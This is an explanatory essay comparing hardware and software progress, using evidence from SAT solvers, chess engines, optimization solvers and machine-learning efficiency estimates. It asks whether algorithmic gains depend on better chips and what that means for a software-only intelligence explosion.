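# How software progress depends on hardware progress in computing and AI

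## Two kinds of progress, and why their speeds might be linked

Computers solve problems far more cheaply than they used to because better chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better programs need less arithmetic to solve a given problem. In several fields, the gains from chips and programs have been of similar size over several decades. That may be a coincidence, or better programs may depend on better chips. The question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and might improve the programs long before anyone could build new chip factories.

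### Chips, money and methods

*Compute* is the amount of computation that someone has available or uses. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Hardware progress* means more computation per dollar from better chips. *Software progress* means any gain in what a given amount of compute achieves, whether it comes from algorithms, training methods or data. Data is included because filtering the text that a language model learns from can save as much computation as a better algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes data for this reason, and suggests that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a misnomer.

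Suppose that training a model to a certain standard takes 10²⁴ FLOP and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the training costs $1 million. Hardware progress then produces chips that deliver twice as much computation per dollar. The training still takes 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cost falls to $500,000. Software progress follows when somebody finds a training method that reaches the same standard with a quarter of the computation, which lowers the cost to $125,000. *Software efficiency*, written A, measures this second kind of progress. If A doubles, the same result needs half the compute, so in this example A has risen by a factor of four.

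If the company then raises its budget from $1 million to $4 million, the price of a given task stays the same, but the company can afford a bigger one. The new chips give it 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which with the new method is equivalent to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one, or 32 times what it started with. Of this increase, a factor of two came from better chips, a factor of four from better software, and another factor of four from the larger budget. The increase from the larger budget is *growth in compute*, which means more computation from buying more chips or running them for longer.

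*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about five to ten per year for frontier models. Better chips and better software both contribute to a decline like this, as do thinner profit margins among the companies that sell access to the models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the issue of profit margins about a similar series of prices.

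Software efficiency also doesn't capture everything people mean by better software. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations, and it is hard to say how many FLOP that change was worth. Efficiency often leads to new capabilities, since a developer who can train the same model for less can train a larger one for the same money. But Forethought argues that new capabilities have done much more than cheaper old ones to make recent AI systems useful, and nobody has a good way to measure most of them on the scale of A.

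### Why better chips and more chips are different things

People use "hardware" to mean both the quality and the quantity of chips, which have different causes. Chips improve through research at semiconductor firms, and their number grows because buyers pay for more of them.

Hardware progress here means higher performance per dollar. NVIDIA's GB300, a recent AI chip, does roughly 200 times as much computation as the company's P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, puts the gain in performance per dollar at about 37-fold. Across all the AI chips sold, performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because buyers have also spent more.

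The same split appears in the largest training runs. *Training compute* is the computation used to train one model, and Epoch AI broke its growth since 2018 into three factors. Each year the chips were about 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and they ran them 1.53 times as long. Because these factors multiply, their contributions are best compared using logarithms, which attribute only about a quarter of the growth to faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth mainly to bigger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips and the power draw of a medium-sized city.

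Compute can grow because chips improve or because people buy more of them, so evidence that software improves when compute grows does not show that better chips are the cause. If chips stopped improving, AI companies could keep adding compute by buying more chips for as long as their money lasted, but a graduate student on a fixed budget could not, and would be affected immediately.

### Hanson's question

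In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms improve at roughly the same rate. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other widely useful product could match. The growth rates of algorithms seemed to be well within a factor of two of hardware's. Part of his evidence came from a draft of Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that put the gains from algorithms at roughly 50 to 100 percent of those from hardware.

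He was puzzled that the two kinds of work resemble each other so little. Huge companies make chips, with massive economies of scale, tight coordination and internal research. Algorithms, he thought, come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another and mostly keep to their own problem area. Two such different processes might advance at similar speeds by luck, but a common cause seemed the obvious guess, and he considered four possible causes.

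One possible explanation is that digital technologies improve fast because they lend themselves to formal reasoning, but Hanson objected that many other digital technologies have not grown nearly as fast. Another is that chip designers and algorithm designers both work with software, so better software might speed up both fields. However, the usual accounts of the two fields don't give productivity software much of the credit. A third is that algorithms may drive hardware progress, with each generation of chips depending on new algorithms for making it. Hanson said only that this was not the story he had heard.

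The remaining explanation was that hardware drives progress in algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on current computers. As hardware improves, designers can try more of these ideas, and some beat the best existing method. This roughly fitted what Hanson had heard about how people design algorithms. But he reached this explanation by ruling out others, much of it on hearsay, and he more or less admitted this by asking his readers for other explanations.

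In a note added on 5 June, he pointed out that hardware could also drive algorithmic progress because people might already know of better algorithms that could not work on smaller machines. Some algorithms have a large fixed overhead that makes them worthwhile only on large problems, so users may slowly switch to them as computers grow.

The two versions are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences. If hardware matters because it lets people test ideas, then nobody had an algorithm that came into general use in 2010 back in 1990, because they lacked the computing power for the trials that would have distinguished it from worse ideas. If hardware matters because it makes computationally demanding methods worth using, the same algorithm may have been published in 1990 but not used widely until problems were big enough to justify it. In AI, the two also depend on different kinds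 of compute. Testing uses *experiment compute*, which researchers spend on trying out ideas, whereas the benefit of a computationally demanding method depends on the training compute of the final model.

They also differ in what could replace hardware. *Research labor* is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Better judgment about which ideas to try could replace some experiments, but it could not make a high-overhead method worthwhile on a small problem. Someone would have to find a different method.

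Some software progress may need no new hardware. For example, a mathematician might prove that a procedure can be done in fewer steps, and programmers could use the result right away on the machines they already own. For Hanson's hypothesis to explain the matching rates, such insights must make up the smaller part of software progress.

### What Hanson inferred, and what his readers answered

If hardware gains drive algorithm gains, algorithm gains should slow when hardware gains do. Hanson expected this to happen soon for algorithms that run one step at a time, because the chips that run them were already improving more slowly. He expected it much later for parallel algorithms. He also argued that governments would do better to subsidize hardware research than algorithm research, because algorithm gains would still happen with less funding, "if just a bit later". For the same reason, he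 thought self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

The advice on subsidies depends on the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which ideas are plentiful and computation is the only scarce ingredient. If skilled people are also needed, cutting their funding would do more than briefly delay progress. Matching growth rates are not enough to tell which is true.

In the comments under the post, one reader who had worked with someone from the chip-design software business thought Hanson had dismissed algorithms as the driver too quickly. Smaller features on a chip bring interference effects that software has to correct for. A modern processor is also too large for people to lay out or inspect by hand, so programs do the layout and search enormous images for manufacturing errors. These programs are highly specialized, but they depend on general advances in scientific computing,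 image processing and optimization. Another reader replied that existing programs could easily design the next chips, and that chipmakers were always waiting for physicists and chemists to develop new ways of printing them. Both could be right, since a new chip can need an algorithm without being delayed by it.

Another commenter argued that we have better algorithms now "entirely because we finally need them". He cited the programmer Rob Pike's rule that fancy algorithms are slow when the problem is small, and that the problem is usually small. He suspected that in the vast majority of cases today's algorithms would have been no improvement for the uses of twenty years earlier. That supports Hanson's second version. It also makes the measured progress look rather less impressive, because an algorithm a thousand times faster on a problem nobody had in 1990 would have been worth nothing then.

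There were also doubts about whether algorithms could keep improving quickly for long. If a problem requires the computer to look at every item, and the best method already does little more than that, no massive improvement is left, however much chips improve. Sorting a list is close to this point. Any link between the rates of hardware and software progress can therefore hold only for problems whose algorithms still have room to improve, and those are also the problems that people choose to study.

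One reader offered what amounts to a fifth explanation, which is not on Hanson's list. The "artisans" are mostly graduate students, he wrote, and universities supply them and their funding as steadily as a large company staffs its laboratories. On this account, algorithms improve because a growing, well-organized workforce keeps working on them, and hardware improves for much the same reason. This is a serious rival because research effort and computing power have both risen for decades, so we can't tell from those trends alone which explanation is right.

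### Why it matters for a software-only takeoff

Hanson's remark about self-improving algorithms has since grown into a debate. A *software-only takeoff* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, without better or more chips. It would begin when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. A company could then run many copies on the chips it already has to find better training methods. Those methods would yield more capable systems, or more copies of them, from the same chips, and these would find the next improvements sooner. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so the loop may instead slow down and stop. The literature usually calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, found one in 49% of its simulations.

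The loop would be quick because it wouldn't depend on making new chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the training of a new leading model at about three months, while new chip technology takes many months to reach the market and a new factory takes years to build. Governments would have little time to react. Many proposed rules also depend on computing power thresholds, such as requiring safety evaluations for any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. These thresholds go out of date as each FLOP achieves more. Power could end up very concentrated among those who already had the most chips and the best algorithms.

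Whether the loop can continue depends on the answer to Hanson's question. AI research takes both thinking and computation, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains, and automation increases only the thinking. If finding good algorithms takes many experiments, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips will spend much of their time waiting to use them. The problem is worse if good algorithms show their advantage only at large scale, because researchers who can run only small experiments could test such an algorithm and discard it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough that works best at scale. For reasons like these, Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on software progress as a personal view, now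 thinks a software explosion is less likely, though still possible. Forethought is more hopeful that the loop could get around the limit, because better algorithms have also reduced the computation that experiments need, which would let the same chips run more of them.

In practice, chips will keep improving, which makes current evidence hard to interpret. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI is already dramatically speeding up its own development, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Part of his evidence is an assessment that METR, an independent evaluation organization, made after three months inside the AI company Anthropic. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so any speed-up there happened while its researchers, both human and AI, were getting more computing power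 every month.

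## How algorithms and chips have compared in chess, optimization and other classical problems

Hanson's puzzle only arises if hardware and software have improved at similar rates. Most of the early evidence for this comes from problems that computer scientists had worked on for decades before deep learning, such as chess, factoring and production planning. These problems are useful for measuring software progress because the task doesn't change, so anyone who can get a twenty-year-old program to run can time it against a new one on the same machine.

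### Grace's six domains

Grace gathered records from six fields rather than running old programs herself, and tried to subtract the contribution of hardware. How well this worked depended on what people had recorded.

The best records were for Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver works out whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The field holds regular competitions in which every program runs on the same computers. The organizers kept the same machines from 2007 to 2009, so the gains between those contests came from software alone. Grace compared the fastest times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests. On average, the times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, when the computers were also newer. Her overall figure for SAT is 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of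 problem.

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, while the computers running them also got faster. Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one will win. To separate the effects of software and hardware, Grace needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. Enthusiasts on internet forums estimated about 60. When a Swedish rating list moved to better computers in 2008, ratings jumped, but Grace attributed only 0 to 30 points of the jump to the doubling of processor speed. If speed doubles every two years, these estimates imply that hardware could account for between 0 and 30 of the 50 points gained each year. An older estimate implied that hardware explained all the progress between 1978 and 1989, which she found implausible. She concluded that hardware supplied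 about half of the progress, but these numbers are also consistent with quite different conclusions.

For Go, she used a similar method and found a similar split between hardware and algorithms. Her data for other fields were less useful. Her chart of physics simulations came from a 2004 report arguing for more support for such simulations, and she thought its compilers had probably picked examples that showed progress. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time used for each record had also risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and she couldn't say how much of the gain came from better methods. In machine learning, most results were percentages of correct answers, which can't be converted into savings in computation.

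Grace's overall figure of 50 to 100 percent is thus a judgment based on a few sparse records. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the figure "with low confidence" and added no measurements.

### The production plan that would have taken 82 years

A much more dramatic figure has circulated since 2010, when the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Designing a Digital Future*. It concerns linear programming, which means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to get the best total within a set of limits. The report cites the optimization expert Martin Grötschel, who estimated that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to this speed-up and better algorithms a factor of 43,000, for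 a total of about 43 million. The council concluded that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed.

Over those fifteen years, software improved by a factor of 43,000, or a little over fifteen doublings, and hardware by a factor of 1,000, or about ten. Software therefore doubled about once a year and hardware about once every eighteen months. Hanson could say that algorithms and hardware grew at roughly comparable rates, and PCAST could say that the gains from algorithms vastly exceeded those from hardware, without disagreeing about the numbers.

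The linear programming example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The 82 years is an estimate, not a measured running time, and it comes from one model among thousands. Grace thought the model had very likely been chosen because its speed-up was large. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that PCAST generalized about algorithms from linear programming alone. The comparison also depends on the period measured. Grace found a chart for another class of linear programs on which algorithms had gained a factor of 3,300 and machines 1,600 by 2004, after which the algorithms barely improved until 2011.

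Estimates are larger and less certain for mixed-integer programming, in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to buy, must be whole numbers. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper whose method depends on mixed-integer solvers, cites a 780,000-fold software speed-up between 1991 and 2015. Grace reported that the commercial solver CPLEX roughly doubled in speed every year between 1991 and 2007 on a set of 1,852 problems, which would amount to a speed-up of about 65,000-fold. But *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes another comparison of CPLEX's 1991 and 2007 versions, on 1,734 problems, that found an average speed-up of 68-fold.

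The most likely reason for such a gap is that the old version never finished many of the problems. With a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem on the same hardware, the 1991 version solved 15% of a set of 1,852 problems and the 2007 version solved 67%. Nobody knows how long the old version would have needed for the problems it didn't solve, so the average depends on what the analyst assumes about them.

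Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 21 years of steady gains in optimization that outpaced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It notes that the benchmark was designed and analyzed by the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers and so has an interest in the result. But the benchmark stopped each search after a maximum time, which made older solvers look faster than they were on problems where they reached the limit, so the true gain on those problems may have been larger.

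### Old programs on new machines

Grace suggested that someone find historical algorithms and run them on modern hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, and also ran modern algorithms on old hardware. They tested three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, running all six on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had fifteen minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

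| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, the two combinations tie at 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

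The two kinds of progress also gained from each other, which is more telling for Hanson's question. The new computer let the old solvers handle 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. Counts like these don't rise in proportion to speed, so the difference may exaggerate the effect. Still, some modern solvers seem to need modern machines. MapleSat19, which won the field's 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the slightly older Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues weren't sure why, but they suspected MapleSat19's data structures and heavy tuning for current hardware.

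The choice of solvers also affects the result. Among the old solvers, siege solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp improved only from 73 to 76. The experimenters left out several solvers of an older design that solved fewer than 20 problems even on modern hardware. Including them would have made the software gains look bigger. They also left out solvers that use several processor cores, so the results don't show everything a modern chip can do.

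Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for linear and mixed-integer programming. To measure hardware alone, they timed the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a recent desktop computer, which was about 20 times faster. That factor ranged from about 15 to more than 45 across problems, and fully loading the new machine with other work halved its speed. They then ran the best solvers of about 2001 and the best of 2020 on the new computer. The 2020 solvers were about 9 times faster at linear programming and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming.

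Part of the 50-fold software gain came from the ability to use more hardware, not from better mathematics. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one and would have left the rest idle.

The factor of 50 also covers only the problems that both generations could solve. On one standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a full day on the modern computer, whereas the new ones typically needed less than two minutes for each. Koch and colleagues tested how the average speed-up on the whole collection would change if they assigned a time to each failure. It was 37 with a limit of one hour, and 8,125 with a limit of 24 hours and a heavy penalty for each failure. They therefore reported the speed-up separately from the failures. A single very large figure for this field may likewise depend on how failures were counted. A recent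 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The average that Koch and colleagues found, 20 times 50, or 1,000, is at the bottom of that range.

Extra computing power helped the old mixed-integer solvers surprisingly little. Only 14 problems took them more than two hours but less than a day, so if they couldn't solve a problem fairly soon, they usually couldn't solve it at all. According to Koch and colleagues, an unsolvable problem almost always becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms then both speed up the solution until the problem is easy, after which gains come mostly from hardware.

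Koch and colleagues also found that algorithmic and hardware progress were diverging. Solvers search a branching tree of partial solutions, and most new algorithmic ideas make the tree smaller. New chips mainly offer more cores, which help solvers explore many branches at once but are little use when few branches remain. This counts against the idea that better chips drive algorithmic progress, at least for these solvers and this period, though Koch and colleagues add that things were different in the past.

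Very large problems are an exception. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no existing program could solve, and the suitable methods needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which was hard to find then. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days. About a decade later, modern software on a large machine solved it in 16.5 hours. Nobody could have developed and tested a method for problems of that size on the computers of 2001.

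The longer history of linear programming fits Hanson's hypothesis better. Machines and algorithms each made linear programs 1,000 times faster to solve between 1987 and 2001, or about 64% faster a year, according to an earlier study that Koch and colleagues review. Over the next two decades, machines gained about 16% a year on the measure Koch and colleagues used, and linear-programming algorithms gained about 12%. Both slowed sharply and by similar amounts, as Hanson predicted for programs that run one step at a time. But the two studies used different problems, and algorithms may have slowed because the field had used up its best ideas. Koch and colleagues report little theoretical progress in those years.

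### A survey of textbook problems

All these measurements come from fields where people thought progress was worth tracking. Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid that bias by starting from 57 algorithm textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. They counted only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and analyzed them mathematically, without running any programs.

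Their measure is the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input grows. If n is the number of items in the input, doubling n quadruples the work for an algorithm that takes on the order of n² steps but only doubles it for one that takes on the order of n steps. Dividing the old number of steps by the new one gives the improvement at a chosen n. If the improvement took t years, the yearly rate is the t-th root of that ratio, minus one.

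One example is the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then n log n, and a 1982 method takes about n steps, the best possible order of growth for this problem. For a list of a million numbers, the improvement from n³ to n² alone cut the number of steps by a factor of about a million.

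Most algorithm families progressed very differently. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large inputs. Some had already reached the best possible method, some remained too slow to use at these sizes, and others may have received little attention. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because researchers switched from exponential-time to polynomial-time methods.

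The comparison with hardware depends on how big the problem is:

| Size of problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly gain of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Improvement in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware improvement only at about a trillion items. The measured rate of software progress therefore depends partly on computer size. In finding the nearest neighbor of a point, for example, the total improvement is 15-fold with a hundred items and about four-million-fold with a hundred million. The algorithms are the same in both cases, but the larger gain requires a big enough computer.

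Counting steps can overstate progress if each step of the new method takes more work. When Sherry and Thompson wrote, the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices had overheads so large that nobody used them in practice. The two were able to reconstruct full step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of algorithm families, and in those families they found almost no general tendency for overheads to grow.

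A more serious limitation is that the survey excludes approximate methods, heuristics that usually work but carry no guarantee, and gains from parallel processing. Much of the progress in SAT, chess and mixed-integer programming is of these kinds. SAT solvers have improved enormously in practice, but the worst case for SAT is still exponential, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement. Their median therefore probably understates progress in practical software.

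The timing of the improvements in the survey fits poorly with Hanson's hypothesis. Computer scientists improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade, although chips kept getting much faster for decades. Many methods may have reached their mathematical limit, and researchers may have moved to approximate ones.

### Two answers from chess

Chess has the longest record of any of these problems, but that record supports opposite conclusions depending on which of two reasonable questions is asked. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, for experiments to separate the contributions of hardware and software. The LessWrong user hippke ran some of them.

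Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A modern program could play as well with about 50 times less computation, while running Fritz on modern chips would cost well over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware has improved by about ten doublings and software by fewer than six.

If the aim is to play as well as a top program of 2015 or later, software accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because the old programs can't reach that level on any computer that anyone could afford. When hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against the modern program Stockfish on a current machine, Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too wide to measure.

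The two answers differ because each further doubling of speed adds less strength than the one before. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke repeatedly halved the computation available to one version of Stockfish. The first halving, from about 17 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 14 Elo points, and the twelfth, to about 4,300, lowered it by 335. A program that already gains little from extra computation can need many times more to match a slightly stronger rival, and may be unable to match a much stronger one. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), on which Thompson also worked, similarly found that steady gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration needed exponential growth in computation. It attributes 49 to 94% of the improvement in these fields to computing power.

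*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by hippke, compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors became about 8 times faster over the same years. That is five doublings for software and three for hardware. In Elo points, the eightfold faster hardware closed 189 points of the gap between the versions. A public rating list put the whole gap at 379 points, so by that measure hardware accounts for half of it. Stockfish's developers, who test each version against earlier ones, put the gap at 631 points, which lowers hardware's share to 30%. All the games were short, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the neural network that helps the 2021 version judge positions.

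Even hardware progress is hard to measure. In 2020 hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that Stockfish could match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. A year later hippke replaced general ratings of processor speed with measurements of how many chess positions old computers could examine. This moved the date to 1997 and reduced the apparent lead of modern algorithms over the software of the time from about fifteen years to about ten.

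Returns diminish unusually steeply in chess, but the same ambiguity affects the other fields. A faster chip speeds up easy and hard problems by roughly the same factor, whereas better algorithms tend to help most with the hard ones. Grace saw this in the SAT competitions, where performance improved by 9% a year on problems that had taken under a second and by 24% a year on those that had taken over 100 seconds. Measuring progress on today's tasks instead of those of twenty years ago therefore tends to shift credit from hardware to software.

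### How close the rates are

Growth rates are easiest to compare in doublings. A 1 in the last column below means that software performance doubled as often as hardware performance over the period.

| Comparison | Source | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One production plan, 1988–2003 | PCAST | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
| Linear programming, 1987–2001 | Koch and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
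| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 20 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Chess, 2013–2021 | *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 8 | 32 | 1.7 |

The figure for matching the 1995 chess champion would be below 0.6. So Hanson's "within a factor of two" holds up fairly well in fields that people have studied hard and measured carefully. The agreement is loose, though, because growth rates that differed by a factor of 1.5 led to a 43-fold difference in speed on Grötschel's production plan.

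One would also expect software to do best in these fields. Companies sell the solvers, programmers compete to top the rankings, and developers tune their programs to the problems used for testing. Grace warned that progress on well-defined measures probably overstates the progress people care about. Sherry and Thompson's survey suggests how much the choice of fields might matter. Nearly half the algorithm families they surveyed gained almost nothing. The median family improved by 28% a year on problems with a billion items, and hardware improved faster. So for each doubling of hardware performance, the median family gained less than 0.6 of a doubling on problems with a million items, and less than a quarter of one on problems with a thousand.

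Those figures are too low for practical software because they exclude approximate methods, and the table's figures are too high because they come from famous fields. The figure for a typical problem of moderate size is probably somewhat below the 50 to 100 percent that Grace reported, with a very wide spread. That leaves less of a coincidence to explain with Hanson's hypothesis. Faster chips are available for every problem, so if hardware were the main constraint on algorithms, far fewer families should have failed to improve while computers became thousands of times faster, leaving aside those already at their mathematical limit.

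## How software and hardware progress compare in machine learning

Hanson's question matters most today in machine learning, where software progress is harder to measure than in chess or optimization. It is easy to time an old solver on a new computer, but the equivalent test for language models would be to train one at today's scale with the methods of 2012, which nobody has done. Researchers instead have two main ways of estimating software efficiency from records of models that companies and universities trained for their own purposes.

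### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least training compute that has reached it. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Software efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. A chip that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same seven years.

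Estimates of how much software has contributed to progress in machine learning depend on the score that models are required to reach. If the score is low, older methods can reach it with a little more compute, so software seems to have contributed little. If it is high, early models might have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach it, so software gets nearly all the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu showed in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that this choice could change the estimated pace of software progress by about a factor of ten. The same problem arises in chess, where software's share of the credit depends on whether a program has to match the champion of 1995 or that of 2015.

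The trend is also noisy because few models have any given score. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through those two models gives an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, per year. A likelier explanation for the gap is that OpenAI was better than xAI at turning compute into performance.

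### Fitting performance to compute and date

The second method uses all the models at once. It relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as it gets more training data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The researcher assumes a formula for the scaling law, adds a term for the date, and looks for the values that best fit the records. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works with a stripped-down version that considers only data:

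ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(data) − g × (years elapsed)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. β measures how much the loss falls as the data increases, and g measures how much it falls each year when the amount of data stays the same. Dividing g by β converts a year of software progress into an equivalent increase in data. For example, if both are 0.1, the ratio is 1, and a year of software progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying the data by e, or about 2.7.

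This avoids having to choose a score. In effect it averages over many scores, as Ho explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). But it needs a lot of data, and the assumed scaling law is unlikely to be exactly right.

Separating the effect of compute from the effect of the date also requires models that used unusual amounts of compute for their time. If every model of a given year had used the same compute, and compute had grown steadily, no fit could separate the two. In the LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one reply says that more such models would help the analysis substantially. However, developers have little reason to tune new methods for small compute budgets.

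Erdil and Besiroglu used this approach for image recognition and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold, and about 22,000-fold over the period.

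### Better labs and bigger labs

The fit behind the 22,000-fold figure assumes that software is equally good everywhere in a given year. Whitfill objects that this would rule out one AI company having better algorithms than another, or companies having better ones than universities. These differences would mainly distort the estimate if they were related to how much compute each lab used. They probably are, because labs try out their methods in small experiments before deciding how big a model to train.

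A correlation between data use and the quality of a lab's methods could bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole advantage to data. This makes the estimate of β too high and the estimate of software progress, g divided by β, too low. On the other hand, a lab with poor methods may use a huge amount of data to keep up, while a lab with better methods doesn't need to. The extra data then appears to help little, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of software progress is too high.

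Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. In experiments that held the algorithms fixed, β was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If the whole difference came from this bias, the fit would overstate the yearly rate about ninefold. Because the rate is a logarithm, a 2.7-fold yearly improvement would shrink to about 12%, which is slower than chips improve.

Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which software actually improved by 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when good methods were moderately correlated with large datasets, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong in the opposite direction. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs differ,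 but they show that the bias could be large. Ho has since described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

One way to reduce the bias is to estimate the effect of compute from models that differ only in size. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had trained the models in each generation with the same methods and data but in several sizes, so the differences in capability came from compute. On average, multiplying training compute by e added 0.168 units of capability. Among the most capable models, capability rose by about 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77,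 which corresponds to a software gain of about sixfold a year (e^1.77).

But three generations from one company are little evidence for a general result. The first two imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues couldn't explain. When the uncertainty in each estimate is included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. When they instead estimated the value of compute from all the models, the gain was only 2.7-fold a year, though they expected that method to underestimate it.

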